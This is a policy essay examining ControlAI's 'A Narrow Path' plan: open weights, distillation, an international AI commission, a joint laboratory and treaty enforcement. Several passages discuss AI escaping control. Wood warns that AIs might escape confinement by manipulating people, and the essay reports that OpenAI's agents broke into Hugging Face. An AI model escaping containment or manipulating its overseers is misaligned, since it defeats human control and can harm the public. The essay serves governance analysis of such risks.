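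Yet Miotti doesn't think models like this should be open to all. He told the Future of Life Institute that a more powerful AlphaFold, covering most of chemistry and biology, could help the wrong people create new pathogens and kill millions. Solving the problem of control would not remove this danger. He suggests that GUARD, the plan's joint laboratory, might share some of its work only with participating governments.

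Miotti's view goes further than the domestic rules that ControlAI has drafted. Developers of small models must also make a safety case, but it has to explain why "the AI won't use the capabilities of concern", whereas the danger here is that a customer will use them. The regulator's AI Safety Board could close this gap by naming pathogen design as a capability of concern and requiring developers to account for what users might do. The company would then find it very hard to publish its model, because the model is meant for designing proteins and filtering out the dangerous knowledge would remove much of the useful knowledge too. It could still sell access, check who its customers are and refuse suspicious requests.

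If it published anyway, the regulator would be even less likely to find the copies than if the model were a chatbot. Specialised models can be small enough to run on a laboratory's own computer, so a user wouldn't need a cloud provider that checks its customers. Someone could also train the model further on data about viruses, and no application licence would apply, as with the start-up's model.

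A separate licence for publication would deal with all of these cases more directly. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* treats creating a frontier system and disseminating it as two activities for the government to license. In AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, a model goes through a period of exclusive use, followed by an outside audit of the risks it poses to society at that time. Depending on the result, the model either becomes open source or passes to a national body or an international consortium. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of release. AI:FAR's delayed audit is particularly useful for biology, because a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once DNA suppliers screen their orders better. ControlAI could add a publication licence without changing the rest of its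 plan.

### Small models and weights already public

Most people who publish models would notice little change. A small language model would need no training licence, and a regulator would be unlikely to ask a student for a full safety case, even though the ban on unbounded systems has no lower size limit.

The brief contains no procedure for recalling weights that are already public, and none would work. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that nobody can recall weights after release and that thousands of versions without safeguards are already in circulation. Miotti said only that if dangerous people have access to a catastrophic system, "you need to find a way to remove access". A regulator could forbid licensed data centres to host a particular model and prosecute companies that build products on it. This would keep the model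 out of ordinary business but wouldn't stop someone planning an attack from keeping their copy.

### What defenders of open weights say

Microsoft (2026) published an AI industry letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the other signatories. The letter's argument is mostly economic. Open-source software gave generations of American engineers something to build on, and the signatories expect the same of AI. They write that AI leadership "will be judged not by one frontier AI model" but by whether a strong open ecosystem reaches every sector. They also want Americans to have more control over the technology they rely on.

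A model could do all of this and still be too dangerous to publish, so the letter doesn't really answer Miotti, but it does describe a drawback of his plan. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever happens to the developer, but one that rents access depends on a company that may raise its prices or change the model.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) raises a more serious objection. If a company secretly controls a powerful model through which people get and produce information, it can shape what they believe and censor what it likes. The essay argues that licensing would close the frontier to everyone outside a few dominant companies, which it calls "an immensely dangerous and brittle path for society". States could also abuse this control. One commentator on the order that made a frontier model unavailable suspected the Trump administration of using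 the law to hurt Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over safeguards on military uses of Claude.

A Narrow Path reduces this danger in one respect, because it would also stop the dominant companies from building superintelligence, so they would control access to weaker systems than the essay warns about. Open weights don't distribute power evenly either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has to run AI on, and a government with a million chips gains more from a free model than a citizen with one chip. Still, the plan would give regulators a great deal of power over what people may use, and a government can't switch off a citizen's own copy of a published model.

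Independent research would become harder too. Outsiders need the weights to study a model's internals or test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning, and Miotti himself hopes that better interpretability will one day make it possible to bound general models. Researchers could keep working on small models, but the abilities that worry him most appear in the largest ones. Companies could give selected researchers access, but they would then be choosing who scrutinizes them, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate. It would be better for the regulator to decide who gets access.

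Many supporters of open weights add that restrictions would keep open models from good people, who could use them to defend themselves, while bad people would get them anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up their position as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This is plausible for cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw before anyone attacks. It's much less plausible for biology, since a new virus can spread faster than people can develop, produce and distribute a vaccine.

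The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The proposals in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* target the Chinese state's efforts to overtake the US more than openness itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* explains that Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The law firm considers this defensible in principle but notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. Governments could solve that problem by paying for the tests.

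### National limits while others publish

Restrictions in one country do little to stop people there from downloading models published in another. China makes the best open-weight models, and they are only months behind the strongest closed ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which Axios describes as approaching the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that Moonshot planned to release the weights, and that Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's open-source strategy in a speech around the same time.

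ControlAI wants individual countries to pass its measures first and then build pressure for a treaty. If Britain passed them tomorrow, a British company could no longer publish a model like the Chinese Kimi K3, but anyone in Britain could still download Kimi K3 itself. Banning its use wouldn't help much, because criminals would ignore a ban that law-abiding companies obeyed. Amodei argues against such a ban in the US because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

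A national rule would therefore delay the spread of dangerous abilities by about as long as open models lag behind closed ones. If that gap is six months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model would become available to everyone about six months later. Software companies could use those months to repair flaws found by the closed model, but six months is a tiny part of the plan's 20 years. The delay would be longer if trailing laboratories depended on leading ones, because a country could then slow the followers by protecting its own models.

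### Distillation

Followers depend on the leaders to some extent through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights. Anthropic says distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly gets around export controls on chips. In its view, distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of the US's, but not level with them.

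Distillation is also an ordinary technique that companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Willison (2026) was surprised that the signatories of the industry letter defended it as "widely used" and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation.

The ban on AI improving other AI would almost certainly cover distillation. This is an inference, since neither ControlAI's brief nor Miotti's interview mentions distillation by name. But the brief says AI systems should not "improve or develop other AI systems", and it makes no exception for a company that distils its own model. The ban would therefore stop many harmless uses of distillation in countries that adopted it, while developers in other countries could continue.

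Companies can try to stop foreign developers from distilling their models by closing the developers' accounts. Amodei admits this is difficult because, as TNW (2026) reports, companies often can't identify the accounts until a lot of distillation has taken place. Closing accounts would not work at all if the weights were published, since anyone who has the weights can distill the model without an account. They can also train the new model on the probability that the original gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. Training the new model might take less than 10^25 FLOP, in which case it would escape the training licence. Keeping weights private gives the developer a chance to notice distillation, though it doesn't guarantee preventing it.

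The US government might go further than closing accounts. According to Axios, the Trump administration has considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of using distillation to steal American AI research. Anthropic wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale" operations. It says an authoritarian state's backing matters far more than whether the resulting models have open weights.

How much a crackdown on distillation would slow China depends on how heavily its laboratories rely on it. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it is not a neutral judge of that. If they rely on distillation heavily, American companies could widen their lead by blocking it better, and a national ban on publishing weights would give more time. If they can do nearly as well without it, they will keep publishing strong models even if American companies stop, and non-proliferation will need China's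 agreement from the start.

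## Building the international body and the joint laboratory

If non-proliferation needs China's agreement from the start, the agreement has to cover what happens when China or the United States suspects the other of cheating. In Phase 0 of ControlAI's plan, countries would sign a treaty on common red lines, the bans and limits that each should also have passed at home. In Phase 1, they would set up the International AI Safety Commission to check on one another, and GUARD, a joint laboratory for research too risky to leave to companies.

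### A treaty before there are inspectors

Under the first treaty, each country would police its own companies through its national regulator. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay from an Apart Research event on weaknesses in the plan, objects that ControlAI doesn't deal with governments that break their commitments until Phase 1, when the treaty is already in force. The countries that sign first would give up the most powerful AI in return for promises.

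Still, a treaty without inspectors may be the only kind that governments can agree on quickly. The model for the Commission is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which got its statute in 1956. Scholefield and colleagues note that the agency's mandate expanded under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A similar wait would use up 12 of the plan's 20 years. *Local detours* proposes offering countries the benefits of membership from the start, including a role in GUARD. This seems sensible, because governments can write that promise into the first treaty long before the laboratory exists.

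No existing body comes close to the Commission. In February 2026 the UN chose the 40 members of its new AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates, as Euronews (2026) reported, and even this drew the objection that it was "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate". An agency that inspects data centres can expect much fiercer opposition than a panel of experts. China may be more open to a world body. According to Völkerrechtsblog, in July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose one. The blog suggests a treaty-based organisation that would monitor compliance and help members obtain AI technology, and that help may well attract more governments than the monitoring.

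### What the Commission would do

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the Commission would track the world's stock of computing power. It would also make sure that every member has a licensing system and enforces the safety conditions, and it would let members monitor each other. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions.

Much of this work would be accounting. Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold to a country, and inspectors can compare that number with what they find. The count would have to be very accurate. Suppose a country has bought a million AI chips, each running at 10^15 FLOP/s, and inspectors can't find 1% of them. Those 10,000 chips, gathered in one place and working at 40% utilization, could perform 10^25 FLOP, ControlAI's threshold for a training licence, in 29 days. If 10% were missing, it would take about three days.

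The Commission would have a Council and an Executive Board resembling the UN Security Council. The Board's permanent members would be major member states and supranational organisations, presumably including the European Union, and each could veto its decisions. The Council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority. An audience question in Wood's write-up of the November 2024 webinar quotes the plan's description of the Board.

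A Board like this would be a poor judge of a complaint against one of its permanent members. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, suggests a separate mechanism for settling disputes, alongside a council for political decisions and an agency for monitoring. Independent judges couldn't force a great power to comply, but a hesitant government would find it easier to join sanctions after a ruling than after an accusation by the offender's main rival.

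Miotti argues that the alternative to cooperation is war. A country determined to prevent superintelligence would eventually have to force the others to stop, including some with nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to try for an agreement, but it doesn't make one more likely to hold. As precedents, Miotti points to the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ban on human cloning. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it, so it supports his insistence on verification better than his optimism.

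### Uranium and computing power

The nuclear comparison is older than ControlAI's plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in spring 2023, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, Carnegie found that the search for a single institution had faded, because AI poses too many kinds of problem, involves too many kinds of actor and has become a subject of rivalry between states. ControlAI avoids the first difficulty by giving the Commission one main danger to prevent and leaving issues such as biased algorithms to others, but its plan still has to contend with the rivalry between states.

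The comparison works best for the physical inputs. Like uranium, AI chips have both peaceful and dangerous uses, and inspectors can count them. Docker named the main companies in the supply chain: Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML makes the manufacturing equipment. If these companies report their sales, the Commission will know roughly how much computing power each country has.

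It is harder to know what a country does with its AI chips than to count them. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a chip just used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays about the same from year to year, while better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model. And a thief can copy a finished model without moving any of the chips that inspectors counted.

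Miotti also notes that a nuclear weapon does nothing until a person uses it or has an accident with it, whereas AI companies are building agents that act on their own. Miotti compares these agents to a foreign adversary or a fleet of human operators working on computers. This difference affects enforcement as well as the size of the danger. The threat of sanctions might stop a government from secretly building a bomb, because that government would be choosing to break a treaty. But an agent could escape from a data centre whose operator and government were both trying to follow the rules, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, and sanctions would do little to prevent that. The Commission would therefore need an emergency procedure for containing escaped models that lets governments ask for help without first admitting a violation.

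### How other treaty proposals differ

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has drafted a much stricter treaty. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, whereas ControlAI would not require a training licence below 10^25. According to MIRI's *Summary*, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have about a sixth of the capacity at which ControlAI would license a data centre. At 40% utilization, they would take about 18 days to reach MIRI's monitoring threshold and five years to reach the ban. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run on site,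 and the treaty's technical body could pause it. A facility that could not show its chips were doing permitted work would have to close.

MIRI would also restrict research into more efficient training, which ControlAI would not, so MIRI's limits should last longer. But persuading countries to sign its treaty would be harder. MIRI concedes that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the political will does not yet exist. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, but companies could no longer train a new one the size of GPT-4.

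ControlAI's plan is closer to the middle of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed in March 2025, although its licensing threshold is at the upper end. Most proposals would start regulating at a set amount of training compute, from 10^21 FLOP in a treaty by Miotti and Wasil to 10^25 in one by the campaign group PauseAI. These thresholds are meant to be revised as algorithms improve. Many proposals would require companies to protect their models from theft, and several would create an international agency.

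The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend would rely mostly on national AI safety institutes, which would audit models and could have a model's development paused. The institutes would have to recognise each other's results, because a government is unlikely to let foreign testers examine its companies' most sensitive models. This requires less institution-building than the Commission, but it would depend on the United States trusting a Chinese institute's audit of a Chinese model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues accept that an international institution might be better for inspections, since it could reduce suspicion between states.

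| | ControlAI | MIRI | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Threshold set by AI safety institutes |
| Who checks | The Commission and its members | A technical body, the US and China | AI safety institutes and accredited auditors, perhaps with international inspectors |
| Joint laboratory | GUARD | None | No exemption for one |

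Scholefield and colleagues also rank ways of verifying compliance by feasibility. Customs and financial records rank highest, followed by remote sensing, inspections and controls built into the hardware. A new Commission could therefore start with shipping and sales data while still hiring inspectors.

### Vetoes and the Baruch Plan

The webinar participant who quoted the plan's description of the Board thought the Board's vetoes would make wide compliance impossible and marginalize other states economically. The participant also blamed the veto for the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

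That history does not clearly favour getting rid of vetoes. *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* describes the Baruch Plan's proposed governing body as having no vetoes and 11 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and six elected states. The plan needed Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over enforcement. A Commission without vetoes might work better, but the great powers might never agree to create it.

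Robert Whitfield of the One World Trust replied that governments could reach an agreement much faster if they kept the vetoes. He proposed two treaties, an initial one good enough for Phase 0 and a later one, closer to the Baruch Plan, for the long term. This order makes sense if superintelligence could be three years away. But the states with vetoes would have to agree to the second treaty, and they would have little reason to. They might find it easier to accept an expiry date in the first treaty, when losing their vetoes would still be ten years off.

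The number of members with a veto also matters. MIRI's draft would at first give one only to the United States and China, and MIRI argues that an agreement stays more flexible when fewer parties have to approve changes. If each permanent member independently had a 10% chance of blocking any given decision, 81% of decisions would pass with two members and 35% with ten. Real governments don't decide independently, but ControlAI's longer list of permanent members would probably make the Board slower.

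Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* includes one alternative, weighted voting, which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank have used since the end of the Second World War. If votes were allocated by computing power and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, any country with more than a third of the world's computing power could still block a decision alone. The United States very likely could, so weighted voting would mainly take vetoes away from the middle powers.

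A more promising approach is to limit what a veto can block. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China must both approve a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site, so either could block one on its own territory. But both would also gather evidence through their own intelligence services. Any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, launch a targeted cyber or military attack. This gets around the veto but allows the kind of conflict that Miotti hopes a treaty will prevent. It would be much safer to give inspectors the right to visit any large data centre without a vote.

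The treaty should also settle what happens when the Board can't agree. If the compute thresholds stay where they are until the Board votes to lower them, a single veto lets the rules weaken as algorithms improve. The treaty could instead lower the thresholds automatically each year unless the Board votes to stop it, so that a veto would keep them falling. MIRI would let the head of its technical body change key thresholds in an emergency for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change.

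### GUARD

GUARD would carry out more advanced AI research than private companies could. Miotti describes it as a CERN for AI, after the European laboratory where many countries share the cost of particle physics. It is meant to give countries the benefits of powerful AI without a race. If no country could do any advanced research, some would be tempted to start their own projects, and one of these might build superintelligence, deliberately or by accident.

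One commenter on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues saw this as a variant of the Manhattan Project, with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability. The commenter thought that letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions might make industry more willing to accept the plan, and would also make GUARD more productive and shorten "the dangerous arms race interval". Selling shares seems like a bad idea, because GUARD's main advantage over a company is that it can spend three years checking a model without losing customers, and shareholders would want it to hurry.

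Even without shareholders, GUARD could end up building the kind of AI that the rest of the plan is meant to prevent. MIRI rejects joint development for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. Scholefield and colleagues also decline to exempt an international laboratory from their rules. When asked at the webinar about experiments under strict military-style security, Wood answered that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and that some AIs may be able to escape any confinement, perhaps by manipulating people. He would forbid certain experiments until it is clear that they are safe.

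Miotti would reply that GUARD is supposed to build controllable AI, not superintelligence, under security as tight as that for national secrets. Such security would make theft harder and reduce the danger from a careless employee, but it wouldn't help much if the researchers misjudged what they were building. That is possible as long as nobody can measure how close a model is to superintelligence. GUARD therefore needs a limit of its own, because otherwise it would depend entirely on its managers' judgement about when to stop. Tolga Bilge, one of the plan's co-authors, had included a limit in an earlier draft treaty. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's joint laboratory would have handled all training above 10^23 FLOP, but nobody could have gone above 2.5 × 10^25, only slightly more than GPT-4 took.

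GUARD would also concentrate power, and a few states may already have entrenched themselves by the time Phase 1 begins. Asked about vetoes, Whitfield said that governments that had managed to stop superintelligence could stand up to the big technology companies, which would leave a problem that is "difficult but not dystopic". That may be true of companies, but it doesn't help against a leading government that uses its position during Phase 0 to demand a permanent seat, a veto and a large say in GUARD.

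*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes that the states keep a way to stop the laboratory. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities. Its members could monitor the organisation and intervene if it abused its position. Their options would range from an off-switch they control collectively to action by a single state in extreme cases. GUARD could adopt the collective switch without much difficulty. Unilateral action is riskier, since a state might resort to it just because it was losing an argument inside GUARD.

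### Nigeria's decision

Docker asked Miotti why Nigeria should join and accept limits when powerful AI might help its economy grow faster. Miotti answered that Nigeria faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else, and that members would share in what GUARD produces once GUARD has proved it safe.

The first reason should persuade the United States or China, whose choices largely determine the risk, but it's a weak reason for Nigeria. Nigeria is safer if the large powers stop building superintelligence, whether or not it signs, and its signature won't protect it if they continue. It could therefore leave the sacrifices to others and invite companies to build the data centres that members no longer allow, so the members can't ignore it. MIRI estimates that even if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would catch up with them within a couple of years unless they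 enforced the limits globally.

The second reason depends on what GUARD would share. Docker said that a real advance in AI can often be used for both good and bad purposes, and wondered whether Nigeria would ever receive such an advance. Miotti accepted the point and replied that GUARD would release only research it had proved safe, and would share some of that only with member governments. Nigeria's health ministry might receive a tool for designing medicines this way, as long as it could keep the tool secure.

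Nigeria would have good reason to doubt this promise. The most valuable results may also be the easiest to misuse, so GUARD could always find a security reason to withhold them. If the Executive Board made the decision, one permanent member could deny Nigeria a result for reasons unrelated to safety. GUARD could keep a model's weights on its own servers and let Nigeria use the model there while watching for misuse. The treaty could also guarantee every member a minimum amount of use, so that members would not have to ask the Board each time.

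Other proposals rely more on trade. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, and cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. Under a scheme by Robert Trager and colleagues, a country could obtain certification only if it restricted its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text by MIRI researchers, would go further and deny non-members any AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

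If the chip-producing countries joined such a treaty, Nigeria could no longer grow faster by staying out, because it could not buy the chips. Withholding chips would probably work better than a promise from GUARD, but Nigeria would be signing under pressure and might look for ways around the rules. It seems best to combine the two, giving members chips for permitted uses as soon as they join and a share of GUARD's results later.

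### A science of intelligence

Phase 2 is meant to give governments a basis for easing the limits. Miotti wants scientists to find out how much intelligence an AI would need to overpower people. Governments could then set the limit some way below that point, allow everything beneath it, and rely less on compute thresholds.

Miotti thinks machine learning researchers have wrongly put raising benchmark scores ahead of understanding intelligence. He would start with rough measurements, such as the remote-worker test, and develop a theory from the results. He points out that the study of temperature began with people putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noting the difference.

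Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to mark the top of a scale of intelligence, the way scientists could freeze and boil water to calibrate a thermometer, so researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems. They would need a large safety margin and would have no direct way to check whether it was large enough. They also couldn't tell from an accurate measurement whether a system was under control, since two equally capable systems could behave very differently. Phase 2 therefore also includes work on AI that is safe by design.

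Someone would still have to decide when the science was good enough to relax the rules, and by then governments and companies would have waited years for the benefits. If the Executive Board made that decision, the veto would in this case make the plan safer, because one cautious member could keep the limits in place.

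## Getting governments to adopt the plan and keep to it

Governments have to pass ControlAI's limits into national law before anyone can vote on an Executive Board, and then keep them in force for two decades. Early readers of A Narrow Path mostly discussed whether its measures were the right ones, while later critics asked how the measures would fare under real governments. ControlAI has been briefing lawmakers since December 2024 to win their support.

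### What the first readers thought

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reviewed the plan in October 2024, the month it came out. He agreed that building superintelligence before people know how to handle it would probably be collective suicide. He also liked that ControlAI had asked what would solve the problem rather than what it could get passed that year. But he called the document "very far from a model bill" and expected many of its provisions to be hard to define or enforce. For example, he thought many people would let AI systems out of their environments on purpose.

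Mowshowitz wanted critics to argue that the plan was insufficient, unnecessary or unworkable, and to look for a less burdensome one that would also be enough. He thought everyone had to accept one of three views: building superintelligence under current conditions will turn out fine, nobody will build it under those conditions, or people must do almost anything to prevent it. One reader rightly objected that there is a large middle ground between the first view and the third. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may want safety tests and strict liability without wanting a 20-year ban. Many of the politicians ControlAI has to persuade probably hold views like this.

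Mowshowitz's review gives a useful, sympathetic account of the plan's purpose, but it doesn't test the details, which he said he had not examined in depth. He also assumed everyone involved understood that it would be premature to write the agenda into law right away, but the plan asks countries to implement Phase 0 immediately.

The November 2024 webinar that Wood chaired was not an independent review either. Miotti was one of the five panellists, and another, Chris Scammell, was a principal author of *The Compendium*, the other document under discussion. The audience asked more searching questions, which Wood published because the panel had run out of time. One participant asked who would choose the guardians against uncontrolled AI and whether the public would know who they were. Wood's write-up included no answer. Another pointed out that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wants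 to speed AI up because he sees it as the fastest way to deal with climate change, and that supporters of limits have to respond to this widespread view. Wood answered a similar question by saying that narrow AI could make decisive contributions to such problems. That is plausible, but it won't persuade someone who expects a general AI to do the same research much faster.

One reader of the announcement followed the footnotes for the factual claims at the start of the plan's introduction and judged that evidence or reasoning supported about half of them. The claim that recent history shows people can create AI to rival humanity rested on a March 2023 article whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test and arrived at a score of 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article didn't support it. The plan also referred to "reasonable" estimates without giving a source.

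The claim of a consensus on extinction risk was better supported, since its footnotes led to statements by Rishi Sunak, Ursula von der Leyen, Sam Altman and leading scientists. But the reader thought ControlAI went too far in presenting one report as evidence that the US government recognized the danger. A second commenter thought the reader had been too generous about the claim that companies regard superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if". One of its two sources was a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, and both often used words like "could" and "possibility".

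The reader quickly checked four claims and left the plan's three phases for another time. The check doesn't show whether the licences or the treaty would work, and the reader thought the plan was about as reliable as other advocacy on AI policy. But ControlAI wrote the plan for policymakers, and an official who follows the first footnote and finds an IQ test may stop reading before reaching the licences.

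In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs short research events on AI safety, invited people to look for faults in the plan. ControlAI deserves credit for helping to host this, and two of the plan's co-authors, Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, gave feedback on at least one entry. Participants worked fast and had a strong incentive to find faults, so the fact that they found some is weak evidence against the plan, and each objection has to be judged on its merits. Gideon Giftson's complaint about vague definitions is clearly justified, because ControlAI's documents still define superintelligence in several incompatible ways.

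### Four weak points in China

The most detailed critique from the event is about what could go wrong after China signs a treaty. Its author argues that writers on AI treaties too often treat countries as single actors, and instead examines the separate incentives of China's regulators, local officials, companies and national leaders.

A Narrow Path calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". They could stop training runs, permanently revoke licences, fire teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI's later briefs do not go this far. One critic doubts that a Chinese regulator could use such powers against the wishes of the leadership or a well-connected company. In this scenario the regulator gives way gradually, underreporting one training run and overlooking a rigged test,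 until a laboratory is well on its way to superintelligence.

The critic mentions an attempt in the early 2000s to regulate the power sector independently, and the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, which the authorities halted in 2020. The Ant Group case is also grounds for hope, because a government that could stop an enormous listing days before it was due could certainly stop a training run. Chinese regulators are probably about as strict as the leadership wants them to be, so the risk that China's leaders might stop wanting to enforce the limits is greater than the risk that they couldn't.

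The critic therefore suggests that the treaty require competence and verifiability instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency working alongside two Chinese bodies that belong to ministries led by the Communist Party. This is probably the essay's best suggestion, because other governments care whether they can check what a Chinese laboratory is doing, not who appoints its regulator. But the nuclear example may be a little too encouraging, since uranium is easier to inspect than computation.

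Local officials in China could undermine even a determined central government. Beijing rewards them for growth, investment and prestige, so they have a motive to protect a successful AI company from inspectors. The critic compares this to China's air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions, disabled monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. They stopped only when Beijing bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams.

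The same could happen in the AI industry. Anhui province already has a "regional champion" in the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built large cloud computing centres. Central inspections would help here too, but a foreign government can hardly demand a clause saying that it doesn't trust Chinese local officials. The critic suggests that the international agency offer equipment, training and standard procedures as technical support, which would give its staff a polite reason to be on site. Greater Communist Party involvement might also help, since research has linked it to more transparent regulation of food safety. The critic isn't sure about this, because tighter central control also makes the system depend more on what the leadership wants.

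Companies might evade the rules even if every official were honest. A laboratory could buy chips on the grey market, train several models that are each below the compute threshold, pass a basic audit and then merge the models into a much more capable system. The critic thinks this could happen anywhere but is more likely in China, where competition is fierce and companies face weaker liability. For example, the retailer Pinduoduo built apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and its internal oversight was too weak to prevent this.

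Technical remedies include logging a model's weights at intervals during training, so that inspectors can later check how the company made it. These measures also require political will, because Chinese chipmakers and data centre operators would have to carry them out. Many Chinese technology companies already have party committees, which the critic thinks could enforce the limits if the leadership supported them.

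The critic expects national governments to be the biggest difficulty. China can't yet make the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it has a good reason to stay in a treaty that gives it access to foreign ones. Once it can make its own, it will have much less to lose by leaving. The United States and China might each then decide that reaching advanced AI first is worth more than the treaty. If one of them openly backed a laboratory that broke the rules, the other would do the same and the treaty would collapse.

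The remedies the critic lists are sanctions, market access, advanced chips with built-in controls, prominent roles in GUARD, exclusive use of tested models and an early promise to share the profits of safe AI. But the chips would lose their appeal once a country could make its own, which is when incentives to stay in the treaty would matter most. Shared research and profits would remain attractive for longer. Chinese leaders would have the strongest reason to stay if they believed superintelligence might kill them too, because making their own chips would not remove that danger. ControlAI would therefore gain more from persuading Chinese scientists and officials of the danger than from improving the rewards.

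### The same problems in the United States

The critic warns against treating China as the main obstacle. The United States and the leading AI companies may currently be a bigger one, and suggesting before negotiations begin that China cannot or will not comply could look like bad faith. China's centralised system might also help, because leaders who wanted the limits could impose them on every laboratory at once.

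The risk that a country leaves a treaty once it no longer needs foreign chips is more immediate for the United States. The critic considers the country self-sufficient already, although a Taiwanese company makes many of its chips. Access to chips might keep China in a treaty for some years, but it gives an American president no reason to join.

American regulators can also lose their independence. Staggered terms and limits on party control would protect ControlAI's proposed commission only as long as a president could not dismiss commissioners early, and Congress could take away its powers by law. An American regulator would at least find it easier to sue a company and win, and a company that disagreed would have to object in open court.

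The largest American laboratories would hardly need grey-market chips, because they can legally use enough computing power to cross any threshold in the plan. That makes large violations easier to spot but also quicker to carry out. The problem with local officials applies least to the United States. Many states compete for data centres, but a federal regulator would send its own inspectors, much as Beijing eventually did over air pollution.

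### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI responds to political resistance by talking to politicians, in a campaign it calls the Direct Institutional Plan. Supporters first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a position. ControlAI calls the plan "simple, obvious even", and invites any citizen or organisation to carry it out independently.

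The campaign kept most of Phase 0's national measures: bans on superintelligence and on AI that does AI research, the duty to show that a system will not use forbidden capabilities, and licensing. It dropped none of them outright, but it made the treaty a later goal, and Phases 1 and 2 hardly feature in it.

ControlAI tested its political outreach in Britain. The fullest account of the results is *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community. The article discloses that Torchbearer Community collaborates with ControlAI, that some ControlAI staff helped found the group, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. Its raw numbers are still useful, but its conclusion that ControlAI is a very good use of donors' money needs more caution.

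A total of 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three people working on British politicians. They held more than 160 meetings, and about 48% of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign then signed. lgonza could find only one serving legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the campaign, the US congressman Ted Lieu.

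lgonza compared this with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, slightly more than the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union. Zero Hour, a small group campaigning for a climate and nature bill, managed about 45 a year. ControlAI's pace is impressive for a group without insiders, celebrities or an existing public movement behind it. But the campaigns asked for very different things, from joining a caucus to backing a particular bill, so the comparison is rough.

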